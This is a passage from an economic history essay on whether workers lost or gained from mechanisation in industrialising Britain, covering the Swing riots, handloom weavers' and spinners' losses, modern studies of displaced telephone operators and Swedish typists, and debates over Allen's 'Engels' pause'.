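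Acemoglu and Johnson combine Thompson's concern with power and Ricardo's concern with the demand for labour. They criticise what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. They argue that workers gain only if technology raises the value of labour and workers are strong enough to claim a share of the gains. British workers in the early Industrial Revolution were badly placed to claim a share because the law restricted their unions and, before 1832, fewer than one adult man in ten could vote.

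The economists' standard model of bargaining, to which they refer, shows how productivity and pay can part company. A worker and an employer divide the surplus, which is the worker's output minus what the worker could earn elsewhere:

wage = pay elsewhere + (worker's share × surplus)

Suppose a weaver produces cloth worth 30 shillings a week, after other costs, and could earn 10 shillings elsewhere. If he gets half of the 20-shilling surplus, his wage is 20 shillings. A machine then raises his output to 40 shillings.

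| | Output after other costs | Pay elsewhere | Worker's share of surplus | Weekly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 30s | 10s | one half | 20s |
| Machine, same bargaining position | 40s | 10s | one half | 25s |
| Machine, weaker bargaining position | 40s | 6s | one quarter | 14.5s |

If his bargaining position stays the same, his pay rises to 25 shillings. But the machine may also destroy other jobs he could have taken and make him easier to watch and replace. If the pay he could get elsewhere falls to 6 shillings and his share to a quarter, his wage falls to 14.5 shillings, although he produces a third more. Acemoglu and Johnson think the move into factories weakened workers in this way, because owners controlled access to the machines and could supervise people closely. They quote Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, who also thought the problem with factory work was its poor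 quality rather than a shortage of it.

Early cotton workers are the best counterexample to the claim that workers need political power. In their best years, before 1800, handloom weavers did well without votes or legal unions because cheap yarn had made them scarce. Scarce workers can evidently gain without political power while the scarcity lasts. Power matters more once employers can easily replace workers, which is also when it is hardest for workers to get.

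A stronger bargaining position also makes each worker more expensive, which gives the employer another reason to buy a machine. Workers who win higher pay without any say over what the firm installs may therefore speed up their own replacement, which is one reason to bargain over machinery as well as wages.

### Telling bargaining from blocking

Workers who bargain are also pursuing a group interest, so a selfish motive is consistent with both this view and Mokyr's. The two views differ on what the workers would have accepted. In the cloth example, workers who wanted a share of the gains would have let the machine run in return for an extra 10 to 12 shillings each, while workers who wanted to block it would have refused any payment its owners could afford.

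By that test, the evidence from Nottingham is mixed. The implied promise to spare firms that signed the price agreement looks like bargaining. But in their letters the knitters also demanded full-fashioned work, which amounted to a ban on cut-up stockings and would have hurt customers who could afford only cheap ones.

The treatment of newcomers would be just as informative. Knitters who cared only about the price of the work should have left a woman's frame alone if she received the full rate, while those defending a male trade would have broken it anyway. The *Nottingham Journal* listed women's frames as targets separately from frames working at reduced prices, which suggests that price was not always the issue, although it did not report what the women earned.

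The timing of attacks does little to show whether workers were resisting a pay cut or a machine. Hobsbawm observed that owners tended to install machines in good years, when other jobs were plentiful, and that by the time a slump came, workers were already employed on the machines. An attack during a slump could therefore be a response to a pay cut or a delayed response to a machine. Comparing places with and without the new machine during the same slump would separate the two explanations much better.

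## Whether workers resisted where they stood to lose: the threshing-machine riots of 1830 to 1832

In the autumn of 1830 farm labourers across southern and eastern England broke threshing machines, burned barns and demanded higher wages. Some farmers received threatening letters signed "Swing", and by October The Times was using the name for the whole movement, though Captain Swing, like Ned Ludd, was imaginary. There were about 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. Some parishes had threshing machines and others nearby did not, so the riots can be compared across parishes in the same bad winter, which is hard to do for the Luddites. If workers resist out of self-interest, riots should have been most common where the machines took away the most work and least common where people could easily find another job.

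### The winter's work

Labourers threshed grain by hand in barns, beating the crop with a flail to loosen the grain from its husk. In winter, when the fields needed few people, threshing provided up to half of their income. One landowner said that in his parish near Canterbury, which had no threshing machines, at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May.

Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but farmers bought more of them after 1810 as prices fell. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) estimate that a worker could thresh about five times as much with a horse-driven machine as by hand, and ten times as much with a water-driven one. These estimates are based on usable figures for only 24 horse-driven machines and three water-driven ones. Women and boys often worked the machines for lower pay, so the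 machines created few new jobs for the men who had threshed by hand.

Unemployment figures from an official survey of 1834 fit this account. Unemployment was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and the gap was about two points wider in parishes with a machine. Machines made no difference to summer unemployment, as one would expect if they took only winter work. The published version of *Rage against the Machines* gives winter unemployment as 7.6 per cent where machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere, but the manuscript's appendix shows that these numbers are gaps between winter and summer. Winter unemployment averaged 12.8 per cent. The survey came after rioters had destroyed hundreds of machines, so it is an imperfect guide to conditions in 1830.

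Labourers in East Anglia had already broken threshing machines in 1816 and 1822. Griffin reports that nearly 120 people stood trial in 1822 and that all but five were farm workers. Some small farmers, who could not afford the machines and had to compete with neighbours who could, sided with the labourers. One of them, named Goose, bribed men to break a machine at Ditchingham in Norfolk.

### Matching machines to riots

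Nobody counted threshing machines at the time. Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for farm advertisements, which often listed equipment, and found 549 that mentioned a threshing machine. They added machines described in county farm surveys, then matched these records against a database of riots that local historians had compiled from court records and newspapers. The combined data cover 9,674 parishes in England and Wales.

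At least one riot occurred in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded threshing machine, compared with 13.6 per cent of parishes without one. After allowing for differences in population, farm employment and distance from the first riot, Caprettini and Voth found that each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

Part of this link is true by definition, since nobody can break a machine where there isn't one. But attacks on threshing machines make up only a quarter of the extra riots, and the rest were fires, threatening letters, wage protests and other disturbances. Newspapers might also have reported both farm sales and riots more fully near the towns where they were printed, but the simple estimate hardly changes when the sample includes only parishes within 30 kilometres of such a town.

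### Towns and common land

Caprettini and Voth expected machines to cause less unrest where displaced labourers could move to a town, and more where landowners had enclosed the commons, because labourers there could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep to fall back on. They split the parishes in half on each measure.

| Parishes | Average number of riots | Extra riots with each recorded machine |
|---|---|---|
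| Far from a manufacturing town | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Near a manufacturing town | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Much land enclosed | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Little land enclosed | 0.31 | 0.22 |

The increase in riots associated with threshing machines was about three times as large in parishes far from manufacturing centres as in parishes near them. Caprettini and Voth also write that parishes near these centres had fewer protests, but their appendix shows that the averages were practically identical. People there rioted just as often, but for reasons that had less to do with threshing.

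Distance is also a rough measure of opportunity. "Near" means within about 74 kilometres of one of fifteen centres, a walk of two days or more. One of the fifteen is Norwich, although Griffin describes East Anglia's cloth trade as in long decline. Moving was also risky, because a parish had to support its own poor but owed nothing to outsiders. The enclosure result is more straightforward, since heavily enclosed parishes had more riots and a closer link between riots and machines. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive.

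### Using clay to isolate the cause

The simple comparison could understate the link between machines and riots if farmers who expected trouble avoided buying machines, or overstate it if something else, such as hard-hearted farmers, led to both. The ideal test would assign machines by lottery, so Caprettini and Voth looked for something in nature that worked like one.

Soil type can be used to estimate how threshing machines affected riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on the heavy clay found in much of Britain. Parishes with lighter soil therefore grew more wheat and had more machines, and farmers could not change their soil in response to unrest. On average, a parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine caused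 about 6.4 additional riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034). Economists call this method an instrumental variable.

The argument depends on that "only". Caprettini and Voth support it by showing that heavy soil was unrelated to population density, the share of people in farming, or spending on poor relief where they have figures. Heavy soil was also unrelated to earlier unrest, but their newspaper search found just 679 arson and machine-breaking incidents between 1758 and 1829, so they could have missed a weak relationship.

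The soil-based estimates of 6.4 to 6.6 riots per machine are about 17 times the simple ones, and missing records could account for most of this gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them. If that ratio held everywhere, there would be about nine real machines for each recorded one, and 6.4 riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 per real machine. The simple estimate would be too low, because more than 40 per cent of the parishes counted as having no machine would have had one. Correcting for this would raise it to about 0.7 as well.

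Even so, the soil-based estimate of 6.4 riots per recorded machine is too large to describe a typical machine. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines in the records would account for about 3,800 riots, but fewer than 3,000 took place in these parishes. Counting the missing machines does not solve the problem, because it only spreads the same 3,800 riots over more machines. The margin of error runs from about 3.2 to 9.5 riots per recorded machine. The lower end is at least possible, since it would attribute roughly two-thirds of the riots to machines.

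In the 2019 revision of their discussion paper *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), Voth and Caprettini suggest another reason for the large estimate. Soil mattered most in big wheat-growing parishes, which employed many people in summer, so a machine there would leave unusually many of them idle in winter. This is plausible, but it also points to a weakness in the design, because such parishes had a long idle season even without machines and might have rioted anyway in a bad year. The method divides by a number as small as 0.034, so it magnifies any such effect about thirtyfold.

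Comparing parishes only within the same county lowers the estimate to 4.4, and the standard measure of how well soil predicts machines falls to 9.3, just below the 10 that economists usually want. Caprettini and Voth changed their method between drafts, using the land's suitability for wheat in one version and adding water power in another, but every version linked machines to riots. The evidence that threshing machines caused unrest is therefore fairly strong, but 6.4 is a poor estimate of how much they caused.

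### Other reasons to riot in 1830

Some districts had used threshing machines for decades without trouble. Griffin notes that labourers in West Sussex attacked them almost forty years after the first one arrived. Something else must explain why the riots came in 1830. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a forest fire, where the question is why the forest was dry, since someone will always throw a match.

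The harvest had failed in 1829, and the spring and summer of 1830 were unusually wet. Controlling for weather and enclosure barely changes the simple estimate, which stays at about 0.4 riots per machine. The weather may well have made labourers desperate everywhere, but it doesn't explain why parishes with machines had more riots.

The role of poor relief in the riots is harder to separate from that of machinery. Parishes topped up low wages from local taxes, and crowds in several places drove out the officials who ran the system. *Rage against the machines* (Caprettini and Voth 2018), a summary for general readers, reports suggestive evidence that the link between machines and riots was weaker where relief was more generous. Their published article omits this finding and says that they lack the data to control for discontent over poor relief or for Irish immigration, which other historians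 have blamed for some of the violence. They therefore cannot rule out that these grievances mattered as much as machines. But, at least for the Swing riots, they answer the claim by Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth that historians have greatly exaggerated workers' fear of machinery.

News of the July revolution in France, and then of one in Belgium, reached England just as the riots began. Griffin finds radical politics in some places, notably Maidstone, where two shoemakers led groups through the countryside. One of the first machine-breakers, from the Elham valley in Kent, reportedly said they would deal with the parsons the next year and make war on the statesmen the year after. Elsewhere crowds made local demands, often for higher wages and more relief, and sometimes for payment for the "work" of breaking the machines. In the east Hampshire villages of Headley and Selborne, where few farmers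 used threshing machines, crowds attacked the workhouses.

Riots also spread from village to village. Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, followed more than 10,000 parishes week by week. A parish's soil and poverty hardly changed from week to week, so a rise in rioting after riots nearby points to contagion. They found that a riot within ten kilometres increased rioting in a parish by more than half. Word travelled through personal contacts and at fairs, while being near a coach stop or a newspaper town made no difference.

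Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, conclude that economic hardship set off the riots and that their spread between parishes more than tripled the effect of hardship. Local leaders mattered only because they helped the riots spread. This spread complicates the test of self-interest, since some villagers joined in because their neighbours had, whether or not a machine had taken their own work. But if riots spread from parishes with machines to parishes without them, comparing the two also understates how much unrest the machines caused.

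### Trials, wages and the return of the machines

The authorities were lenient at first. The court gaoled the Elham men for only four days, which labourers elsewhere took as approval. The new government that took office in November 1830 sent troops and set up special courts in five southern counties. Griffin reports that these courts sentenced 227 people to death, although only five were hanged. Across the country the state executed 19 people, imprisoned 644 and transported 505 to Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania. Aidt and colleagues find that arrests reduced later rioting in the same parish but not in neighbouring ones.

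Many farmers had agreed to higher wages when crowds confronted them, but most soon cut wages again. By 4 December, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex were complaining to magistrates that their parish had broken its agreement. Some landowners made a more lasting concession by letting small plots to labourers.

The rioters had more success against the machines. Hobsbawm thought this was the most effective machine-breaking of all, because threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". According to Griffin, they came back into general use in many districts at the start of the 1840s. Farmers who repaired or replaced a machine risked having their barns burned.

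In their 2019 revision, Voth and Caprettini searched newspapers from eight years between 1832 and 1853 to test whether the riots had slowed the adoption of machines. Among parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine, those at the average distance from an attack later acquired 42 per cent more threshing and mowing machines than those where one had occurred. In a separate comparison, parishes at the average distance of 32 kilometres had a third more inventors who took out patents in the following decade. Voth and Caprettini concluded that the riots had slowed both patenting and the adoption of machinery "for decades".

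That claim does not appear in the abstract of an early draft, *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2016). It appears in the 2018 summary and the 2019 revision, but not in the article published in 2020. The patent records end in 1843, so they can support a slowdown of about ten years but not of decades. The evidence on machines covers a longer period, but farmers in districts with a history of arson had good reason not to advertise a threshing machine, and the data would not distinguish an unadvertised machine from no machine. Griffin's account makes a delay of about ten years believable without these figures.

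A delay of that length may have cost farmers little. William Cobbett, a radical journalist who had defended machinery in 1816, argued after the riots that threshing machines were hardly profitable. He wrote that men who lost their threshing work ended up doing useless jobs for their parish, so it was better to let them thresh. A farmer who paid local taxes to support these men did not save their full wages by buying a machine.

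The riots may have had a larger effect on Parliament than on farming. The Duke of Wellington's government, which had made no progress on electoral reform, fell in November 1830 at the height of the riots, and the Great Reform Act followed in 1832. Aidt and Leon-Ablan give the riots a key role in its passage, drawing on work by Aidt and Raphaël Franck, who argue that fear of revolution made reform easier to pass. Revolution abroad and agitation in the towns also added to the pressure for reform, so it is difficult to say how much the labourers contributed. Few of them gained the vote. The official inquiry that followed blamed the riots largely on the failings of poor relief, and in 1834 Parliament passed a new Poor Law that made relief harder to get.

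## What displaced workers lost, and for how long

Threshing by hand had given farm labourers up to half of their winter income, and threshing machines left them their summer work. Handloom weavers, however, depended on weaving all year round. Unusually good records of their pay survive, and these make it harder to blame the power loom for the weavers' poverty.

### The weavers' pay

In 1806 a cotton weaver working at home on a handloom earned about 240 pence a week. By 1820 he earned 99 pence, and by 1830 only 75. Pay in the cotton mills hardly changed, at 121 pence in 1806 and 124 in 1820, so weavers went from earning twice as much as mill workers to earning a fifth less. The statistician G. H. Wood compiled these figures in 1910. Acemoglu and Johnson adjust them for prices and find that weavers lost more than half of their real wage between 1806 and 1820, while mill workers lost about a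 tenth.

A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured weavers' loss by how much food their pay could buy. It worked out how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could get if he spent his whole week's pay on one of them. The average of the four fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

Robert Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, sets the number of weavers beside the spread of the machine.

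| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly pay (pence) | Power looms | Cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1830–32 | 227,000 | 75 | 100,000 | 55% |

*Pay is Wood's series. In the last row, pay is for 1830 and the other figures are for 1832.*

None of these figures is exact. Manufacturers paid weavers by the piece, so weekly earnings depended on how hard each person worked. Weavers seem to have worked harder as rates fell, so weekly figures understate the fall in hourly pay. By some accounts, a weaver in the 1790s earned 40 shillings for four days' work, while one in the 1830s worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for far less. But much of the testimony comes from inquiries that the weavers had petitioned for, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that the Hammonds found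 similar accounts from people with no sympathy for the weavers. The number of weavers is even less certain, with estimates for the early 1830s ranging from 200,000 to 250,000.

Allen also dates the collapse later than Wood does. He thinks weavers did well until about 1817, two years after the war with France ended, and then became poor. In both accounts, weavers were badly off by the 1820s.

### A collapse before the machines arrived

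Weavers' weekly earnings fell by 165 pence between 1806 and 1830. They had already fallen by 141 pence by 1820, when power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth. In Bolton, the rates for weaving muslin, a light cotton cloth, began to fall after 1800. At that time William Horrocks of Stockport, who built the first commercially successful power loom, had about fifty machines running.

Much of the early fall in weavers' pay was the end of a boom. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Then spinning machines flooded the market with cheap yarn, and manufacturers competed for people to weave it. Allen estimates that between 1793 and 1817 this scarcity of weavers kept their pay on average 93 per cent above what the old ratio would have given them. Losing that premium alone would have cut their pay by 48 per cent. His estimate implies a normal wage of roughly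 124 pence in 1806, and weavers' pay had fallen well below that by 1820.

Competition from newcomers helped to eliminate weavers' pay premium. A loom cost little, a family could work it at home, and the number of weavers rose by 30 per cent between 1806 and 1820 even though pay was falling. Allen describes the premium as a return on a scarce skill, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson say that weaving took no great skill. A trade that people could learn quickly would not normally keep such a premium for 25 years, but demand may have grown faster than the number of weavers, which Allen estimates at 37,000 in 1780 and five times as many by 1806.

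War and lost markets did further damage, as they did in the stocking and woollen trades, but they do not explain why weavers' pay failed to recover. When war with France resumed in 1803, weavers' earnings dropped briefly and then rose again. After 1815 they kept falling, and the weekly earnings of a typical Lancashire weaving family of six halved between 1814 and 1819.

The power loom is the likeliest reason that this slump was different, because it could lower weavers' pay without weaving much cloth. Allen calculates what a weaver could earn from the price of what he made:

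weekly pay = (price of a piece − yarn − manufacturer's costs) × pieces woven in a week

A standard 29-yard piece of cotton for printing sold for about 300 pence on average between 1800 and 1817, and a good weaver made about 2.1 pieces a week. If competition had pushed the price down to 245 pence, a fall of 18 per cent, while yarn and other costs stayed the same, his pay would have fallen by about 116 pence a week (55 × 2.1), nearly half of what he earned in 1806. A factory that could sell at 245 pence would have had this effect even if it supplied only a small part of the market.

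Early factories could not sell that cheaply. Horrocks's loom of 1802 averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver. It was still profitable because it ran for longer hours, the women who worked it earned less than handloom weavers, and a new machine for stiffening the yarn let one weaver and an assistant mind two looms. But it could compete with handloom weavers only while they earned boom-time pay. To sell cloth at 245 pence, a factory needed power looms that averaged about 70 passes a minute, a speed reached shortly before 1822. From then on, competition from power looms held handloom weavers' pay down to roughly its level before the boom, and pay fell further as the looms got faster. Average speeds reached about 100 passes a minute by 1836 and 130 in the 1840s.

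Crowding and bad trade therefore explain most of the fall in weavers' earnings before about 1813, and the power loom explains much of the failure to recover. When a crowd burned the steam looms at Westhoughton in April 1812, power looms wove about 1 per cent of the country's cotton cloth. The crowd would have been mostly wrong to think that power looms had already ruined them, but right to fear that the looms eventually would.

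### Why the weavers stayed

Handloom weavers did not leave the trade in large numbers until the 1830s, although mill workers had earned more than they did since about 1815. Few could have found work in a mill, though the historian David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, attributed the delay to the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not give up their independence for factory discipline. Many weavers did dislike the mills, but in 1820 weaving factories employed about 11,000 people, mostly women, or one for every 22 handloom weavers. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a man at a handloom. Spinning had already moved into factories, no other industry in Lancashire was booming, and enclosure had made it harder to return to farming.

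Low pay also kept the handloom in business, because it reduced what an owner could save by replacing it. By the 1840s, power looms had driven most of Britain's cotton handloom weavers out of the trade. The machines needed only minor changes to weave linen, but Irish manufacturers still gave the work to handloom weavers in Ulster who earned about a shilling a day. Famine and emigration then reduced the number of workers, wages rose in the 1850s, and the manufacturers began to buy power looms. Allen thinks high pay during the cotton boom made even a slow power loom worth developing, and that without the boom perhaps nobody would have invented a commercial one.

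The number of cotton handloom weavers fell from 188,000 in 1835 to 60,000 in 1845, while the number of power looms doubled. The fall was too fast to be explained by old age and death alone, so many weavers must have left the trade once there was other work. This suggests they had stayed for lack of other jobs more than out of obstinacy. But a weaver who was 20 in 1806 was almost 60 by 1845, and his pay had been falling for most of his working life.

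### What the hand spinners lost

Weavers kept working for less pay, while most hand spinners lost their work. Schneider estimates that there were 700,000 hand spinners in 1770, nearly all of them women. The historian Craig Muldrew puts the number higher, at perhaps a tenth of England's population. Historians reach these estimates partly by working out how much labour the quantity of cloth must have required. By either estimate, spinning was probably the largest source of employment outside farming.

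Spinners lost work in stages because machines took over different fibres at different times. Campop (2025), a Cambridge research group on population history, dates machine spinning to the 1740s for silk and the 1780s for cotton, with linen and wool later. Women moved between fibres, so a cotton spinner who lost her work could turn to wool for a time. This may be why the social investigator Frederick Eden found only a handful of places in 1797 where women had little or seasonal work. But hand spinning of wool was already disappearing. In a 1794 complaint reprinted by Fordham University, the writer said that with the new wool-spinning machines "20 Girls do the work of 2,000 Women and Children".

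Schneider compared conditions over time in parishes that the travel writer Arthur Young had described around 1770. Young reported spinning in more than 40 per cent of them, and little or irregular work for women in only one. In the official survey of 1834, half of these parishes reported little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth said the work was seasonal. An earlier version of Schneider's research, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), dates the effects from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s.

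The parishes reported a lack of work for women rather than an unwillingness to work. This counts against some scholars' argument that women gave up paid work because they preferred housework or leisure, though the parishes' replies do not record what the women wanted.

Historians also disagree about how much spinning had paid. Allen believes that by the end of the seventeenth century spinners had become scarce and their wages had jumped, which gave inventors a reason to replace them. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected wage evidence and found that pay was modest and did not rise in the eighteenth century. They think the merchants who gave out the work often acted together to hold pay down, and that charities and parish officials supplied these merchants with poor women who would accept low pay. Allen replied in *Spinning their wheels* that their records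 give earnings but not hours, so they cannot show whether hourly pay was low or the women worked only part of the day.

Allen's objection matters much more for explaining why people built the machines than for measuring what families lost. A household that had relied on a few pence a day from spinning lost that income, however many hours it had taken to earn. Spinning also gave women work in the months when farms did not need them, so even a small income could decide whether a family got through the winter. Allen himself thinks the loss drove farm labourers' families from white bread, beef and beer to potatoes and porridge, and he blames it, more than population growth, for the rising cost of poor relief.

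Machines were not the only cause of falling pay. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older general history, reports that spinners in the eastern counties were earning 4 pence a day, down from 7 or 8 pence forty years earlier, and links the distress there to the trade's move to other districts. A woman in Norfolk could not easily have told whether she was losing work because of machines or because the trade was moving to Yorkshire, and the effect on her household was much the same.

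### Telephone operators and Swedish typists

Wood and Young recorded trades and places. Modern researchers can follow individuals, and so can compare displaced workers with similar people whose jobs survived.

In 1920 telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a board. Over the next two decades AT&T replaced them, one city at a time, with switches that callers worked by dialling. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had made the change by 1940. The timing was partly chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't get them until 1939.

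They used family-history records to trace women from one census to the next, because most women changed their surname at marriage. They compared operators with working women of the same age and background from the same neighbourhood. In cities that still used manual switchboards, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be working as operators ten years later. In cities that had automated, the gap was 8 to 9 points smaller, so automation had ended about a third of the operator careers that would otherwise have lasted that long. Some women found other work with the telephone company. Others left paid work, and those who stayed in it were more likely to have lower-paying occupations.

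A survey that the US Department of Labor published in 1933 included 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories, and 27 had no new job. Many of those with new jobs had been unemployed first and earned less than before.

Losses were smaller in Sweden at the end of the century. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) focused on workers who were 25 to 36 in 1985 and followed them until 2013. They used American records to identify occupations, such as typist, in which employment had since shrunk by at least a quarter. They compared Swedes who started in those occupations with others of the same sex, age, education, income and region.

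Workers in declining occupations earned about 5 per cent less over the 28 years and worked about six months less. When Edin and colleagues compared them only with people in similar occupations and industries, the gap shrank to about 2 per cent and two months. Even the smaller earnings loss equals between one and two years' starting pay, spread over a career. About a third of the lost working time was spent unemployed, and just under a tenth was spent retraining. The gap in annual earnings widened during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s.

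Edin and colleagues regard these figures as upper limits. Workers in the comparison group probably gained from new technology, so part of the gap reflects their gains rather than the typists' losses. But the Swedish setting was also favourable, with rising wages, strong unions and state-funded retraining. Edin and colleagues do report similarly modest losses in the United States, although the American estimates are less precise. An occupation can also shrink over thirty years largely through retirement and reduced hiring. The earnings estimates are for people who were 36 or younger at the start, so they are weak evidence about someone who loses a trade at 50. Among workers already middle-aged in 1985, Edin and colleagues found that occupational decline led to slightly earlier retirement.

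### Age, place and the next generation

In the telephone study, older workers lost more than younger ones. Automation cut the chance of still being an operator ten years later by about 5 percentage points for women aged 16 to 20, and by 12 to 14 points for those aged 26 and over. The proportional loss was similar, around three in ten careers in each group, but far more of the older women had made the job a career. They were also more likely to leave paid work afterwards. This agrees with Mokyr's argument that machines do the most harm to people who have spent years on one skill.

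Skill alone does not explain who suffers, however. Weaving was fairly easy to learn, yet weavers lost far more than the Swedish workers. Edin and colleagues expected that if changing jobs were easy, the best typists would lose most, since few of them would also be the best cashiers, while the worst typists would lose little. Instead, they found that people in the lowest-paid third of a declining occupation lost the most, 8 to 11 per cent of their career earnings and more than a year of work. This is probably because less able workers take longer to find a new job.

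How much workers lost also depended largely on where they lived. Spinners in the arable counties lived far from the mills, and weavers were concentrated in Lancashire, where the only growing industry was the one that had displaced them. In America, the young women who would have become telephone operators had more trouble finding other work in cities that depended on manufacturing, and during the Depression. Where other employers were hiring, these women did well. The dial telephone removed about 2 per cent of the jobs held by young white American-born women, but their employment rate did not fall. More became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed such workers before, and others took lower-paid work serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell, though their wage data are limited.

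The spinners' daughters had no such replacement. Spinning had been the largest trade for women, whereas the operators' successors needed replacements for one job in fifty, in cities where offices were growing. The women who lost cotton spinning in the 1780s were mostly old or dead by 1834, when a third of parishes were still reporting little or irregular work for women. Schneider thinks the lost work helped to push women out of paid employment, and the level of women's employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. Law and custom also kept women out of many jobs, so he cannot attribute all of that delay to the spinning machine.

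## When workers as a whole gained

Weavers and hand spinners lost badly, but most British workers did neither job, and some earned more because of the new machines. There is a good case that workers as a whole gained over a full century. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, an encyclopedia article, estimates that the poorest 65 per cent received 29 per cent of national income in 1760 and 25 per cent in 1860. Income per person doubled, so their real income still rose by more than 70 per cent. The dispute is mainly about the decades before 1840, when the Luddites and the Swing rioters were alive.

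### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused English factory owners of growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009) argues in *Engels' pause* that this was largely true of the preceding decades, though conditions were starting to improve as Engels wrote. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, but the real wage rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

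By Allen's estimates, owners of capital took most of the early gain. Their share of national income rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. He calculated profits by subtracting wages and rents from national income, so any error in his figures for wages or output also affects his figures for profits.

Allen's explanation starts from a shortage of capital. New machines needed mills to house them, and a growing population that was moving to towns needed houses and streets. Firms could seldom use extra workers in place of equipment. Allen estimates that a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital would have led employers to increase capital per worker by only about 2 per cent. When technical progress sped up after 1800, demand for capital therefore grew faster than the supply, and the yearly return on capital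 rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20. Workers were plentiful relative to equipment, so they could not push up their pay.

The higher profits then paid for more capital. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so landowners and capitalists did all the saving. Allen estimates what part of their incomes they saved:

saving = (0.196 × profits) + (0.138 × rents)

In 1800 profits made up about 26 per cent of national income and rents 18 per cent, so about £7.60 of every £100 of income was saved. By 1850 profits were 42 per cent and rents 10.5 per cent, and saving had risen to £9.70 of every £100. Around that time the country had enough capital to match its technology. The profit share stopped rising, and wages began to grow with output per worker.

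Allen tested this account by changing the history in his model. Without population growth, wages hardly lagged behind output, because there were fewer new workers to equip and house. Without faster technical progress, neither output per worker nor inequality rose. He had fitted the model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, yet it also reproduced the timing of the pause between those years. He concluded that the wars with France, the Corn Laws (which taxed imported grain until 1846) and cheap American grain after 1870 were not the main causes of what happened to wages. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can fit without these events even if they were important.

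If Allen is right, the larger share that workers demanded in 1811 would have reduced investment that the country needed, because they would have spent the money. But in his own formula, capitalists saved more of each pound than landowners did, so moving income from landowners to capitalists would have raised investment without lowering anybody's wages.

### Disputed wages and prices

Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian who produced some of the output estimates that Allen used, rechecked the figures in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). He finds that Allen's method gives a 39 per cent rise in output per worker, not 46. The 12 per cent rise in wages came from a series by Charles Feinstein, and using the price index that Allen preferred raises it to 18. Carl Benedikt Frey's 2019 book on automation, *The Technology Trap*, had already brought the original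 figures of 46 and 12 per cent to a wide audience.

To calculate real wages, historians must decide what workers bought and what it cost. Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life. It estimated that a typical working-class family in the 1850s was less than 15 per cent better off than one in the 1780s. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimated that real earnings rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840. His figure was higher mainly because he used a different price index. In *Pessimism preserved* (2007), Allen accepted some of Clark's price series as improvements but thought that many of the changes made the index worse. An index combining what Allen considered the best parts of both was much closer to Feinstein's.

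Clark also estimates that output per person grew by 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, against Crafts's earlier estimate of 73 per cent. If wages grew faster and output more slowly than other historians believe, workers were the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Clark's low output figure depends on Britain already having a high income in 1801. He infers from the rents of charity-owned land and houses that property owners hid much of their income from the income tax. Allen replies that these were rents on new leases, which were higher than average rents during wartime inflation. This is a good objection to Clark's output figures, but it does not affect his wage figures. When Allen put Clark's wage series into his own model, he still found a pause, though a milder one.

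Another weakness of most wage series is that they multiply a day's pay by an assumed 250 working days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided this by collecting 6,800 payments to men hired by the year and adding the value of their food and lodging. Crafts reports that their series rises by 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840, close to the growth in output per worker. Comparing it with day wages, they infer that the working year lengthened from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Workers therefore probably earned their higher incomes by working more days. A labourer who worked 300 days instead of 250 at the same real daily pay would have had a fifth more income but fifty fewer days of rest.

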